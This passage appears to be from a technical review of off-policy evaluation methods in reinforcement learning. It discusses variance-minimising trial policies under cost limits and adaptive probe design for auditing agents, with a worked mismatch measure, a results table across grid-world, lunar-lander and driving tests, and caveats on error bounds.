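A live trial can run a policy other than the target policy. Suppose action A always earns 0.1 and action B always earns 0.6, and the target policy takes B 20% of the time. Its value is 0.2, and its returns have a variance of 0.04. If the trial takes B 60% of the time instead, the importance-weighted reward is 0.2 for either action, so the variance is zero. But if B is also the dangerous action, this trial is three times as dangerous as running the target policy.

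*Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) chooses the trial policy that minimises the variance while keeping expected cost within a limit. In the strictest setting, the limit is the target policy's cost, which would rule out the 60% trial above. On five simulated robot tasks, the method matched the accuracy of 1,000 target-policy trajectories at 25% to 58% lower cost. In a grid world, an earlier method without the limit incurred about 1.6 times the target policy's cost per trajectory.

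The limit provides little protection if the target policy is dangerous, because the trial may then be just as dangerous. The method also has to learn the trial policy from existing records, and Chen and colleagues recommend running the target policy when there are too few records.

### Filling the gaps in existing records

Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, start from the records that the evaluator already has. They add a small number of live trajectories, called *probes*, where the records are thin. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of its time that the target policy spends on each state–action pair, with later steps discounted, and let q(s, a) be the corresponding share in the records and probes combined. Their measure of mismatch is

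$$\Psi(q)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}.$$

Ψ(q) is the mean squared weight for single state–action pairs instead of whole trajectories. It equals 1 when the data match the target policy exactly, and grows without limit as a pair that the target policy visits becomes rarer in the data. For a fixed probe policy and sufficiently accurate estimates of the visit shares, the mean squared error is provably at most CΨ(q)/n, where C is a constant that does not depend on n.

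Suppose the target policy spends half its time in a region that makes up only 1% of 1,000 existing records, so Ψ is about 25. Adding 100 trajectories from the target policy lowers Ψ to 4.8, but half of their steps go to situations the records already cover well. Adding 100 probes that stay in that region instead lowers Ψ to 2.8. In practice, a probe may have to pass through other states to get there, so the method considers only patterns of visits that some policy could produce.

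The evaluator works in rounds, three in their experiments:

1. Estimate from all the data so far how states follow one another and how often the target policy would visit each pair.
2. Find the achievable pattern of visits that would reduce the mismatch most, and the policy that produces it.
3. Run that policy for this round's share of the probes and add the results to the data.

After the last round, marginalised importance sampling combines the records and probes into one estimate. The table shows root-mean-square errors for a small grid world, a simulated lunar lander and a driving simulator that uses real traffic recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The three use different reward scales, so errors are comparable only within a row.

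| Test | Records | Probes | Records only | Probes from target policy | Designed probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Grid world | 100 | 200 | 2.97 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Lunar lander | 1,000 | 10 | 11.0 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| Lunar lander | 1,000 | 200 | 11.0 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 200 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
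| Driving | 500 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

The true value in the grid world is 3.016, so the estimate from records alone was hardly better than a guess of zero. Five times as many records reduced its error only to 2.4, while five designed probes reduced it to 0.29. More records helped little because the old policy mostly stayed on the wrong side of a wall.

Designed probes helped most when the budget was small. With 200 probes in the driving test, they had no clear advantage over running the target policy. With 500 records and 100 probes, running the target policy did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error. The lunar lander remained difficult, with an error of 4.9, about a third of the true value of 14.

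The driving result is also narrow. The records came from human drivers and the target was a trained driving policy, but the probes ran in the simulator. The return penalizes leaving the road or hitting something, over at most eight seconds. With a discount factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second, a collision after three seconds counts only 4% as much as an immediate one, so the test measures how well the method estimates very short-term safety.

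The method does not limit how dangerous the probes can be, and it produces an estimate without a lower confidence bound. Li, Bi and Ding prove a finite-sample error bound for the full procedure, but it divides by the square of a small constant that stabilises the weights. They set this constant to one millionth in the grid world, which makes a single term of the bound exceed a billion. An operator with 200 live trials who needs a guarantee could run the target policy in all of them. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a width of 0.087 at 95% confidence when returns lie between 0 and 1.
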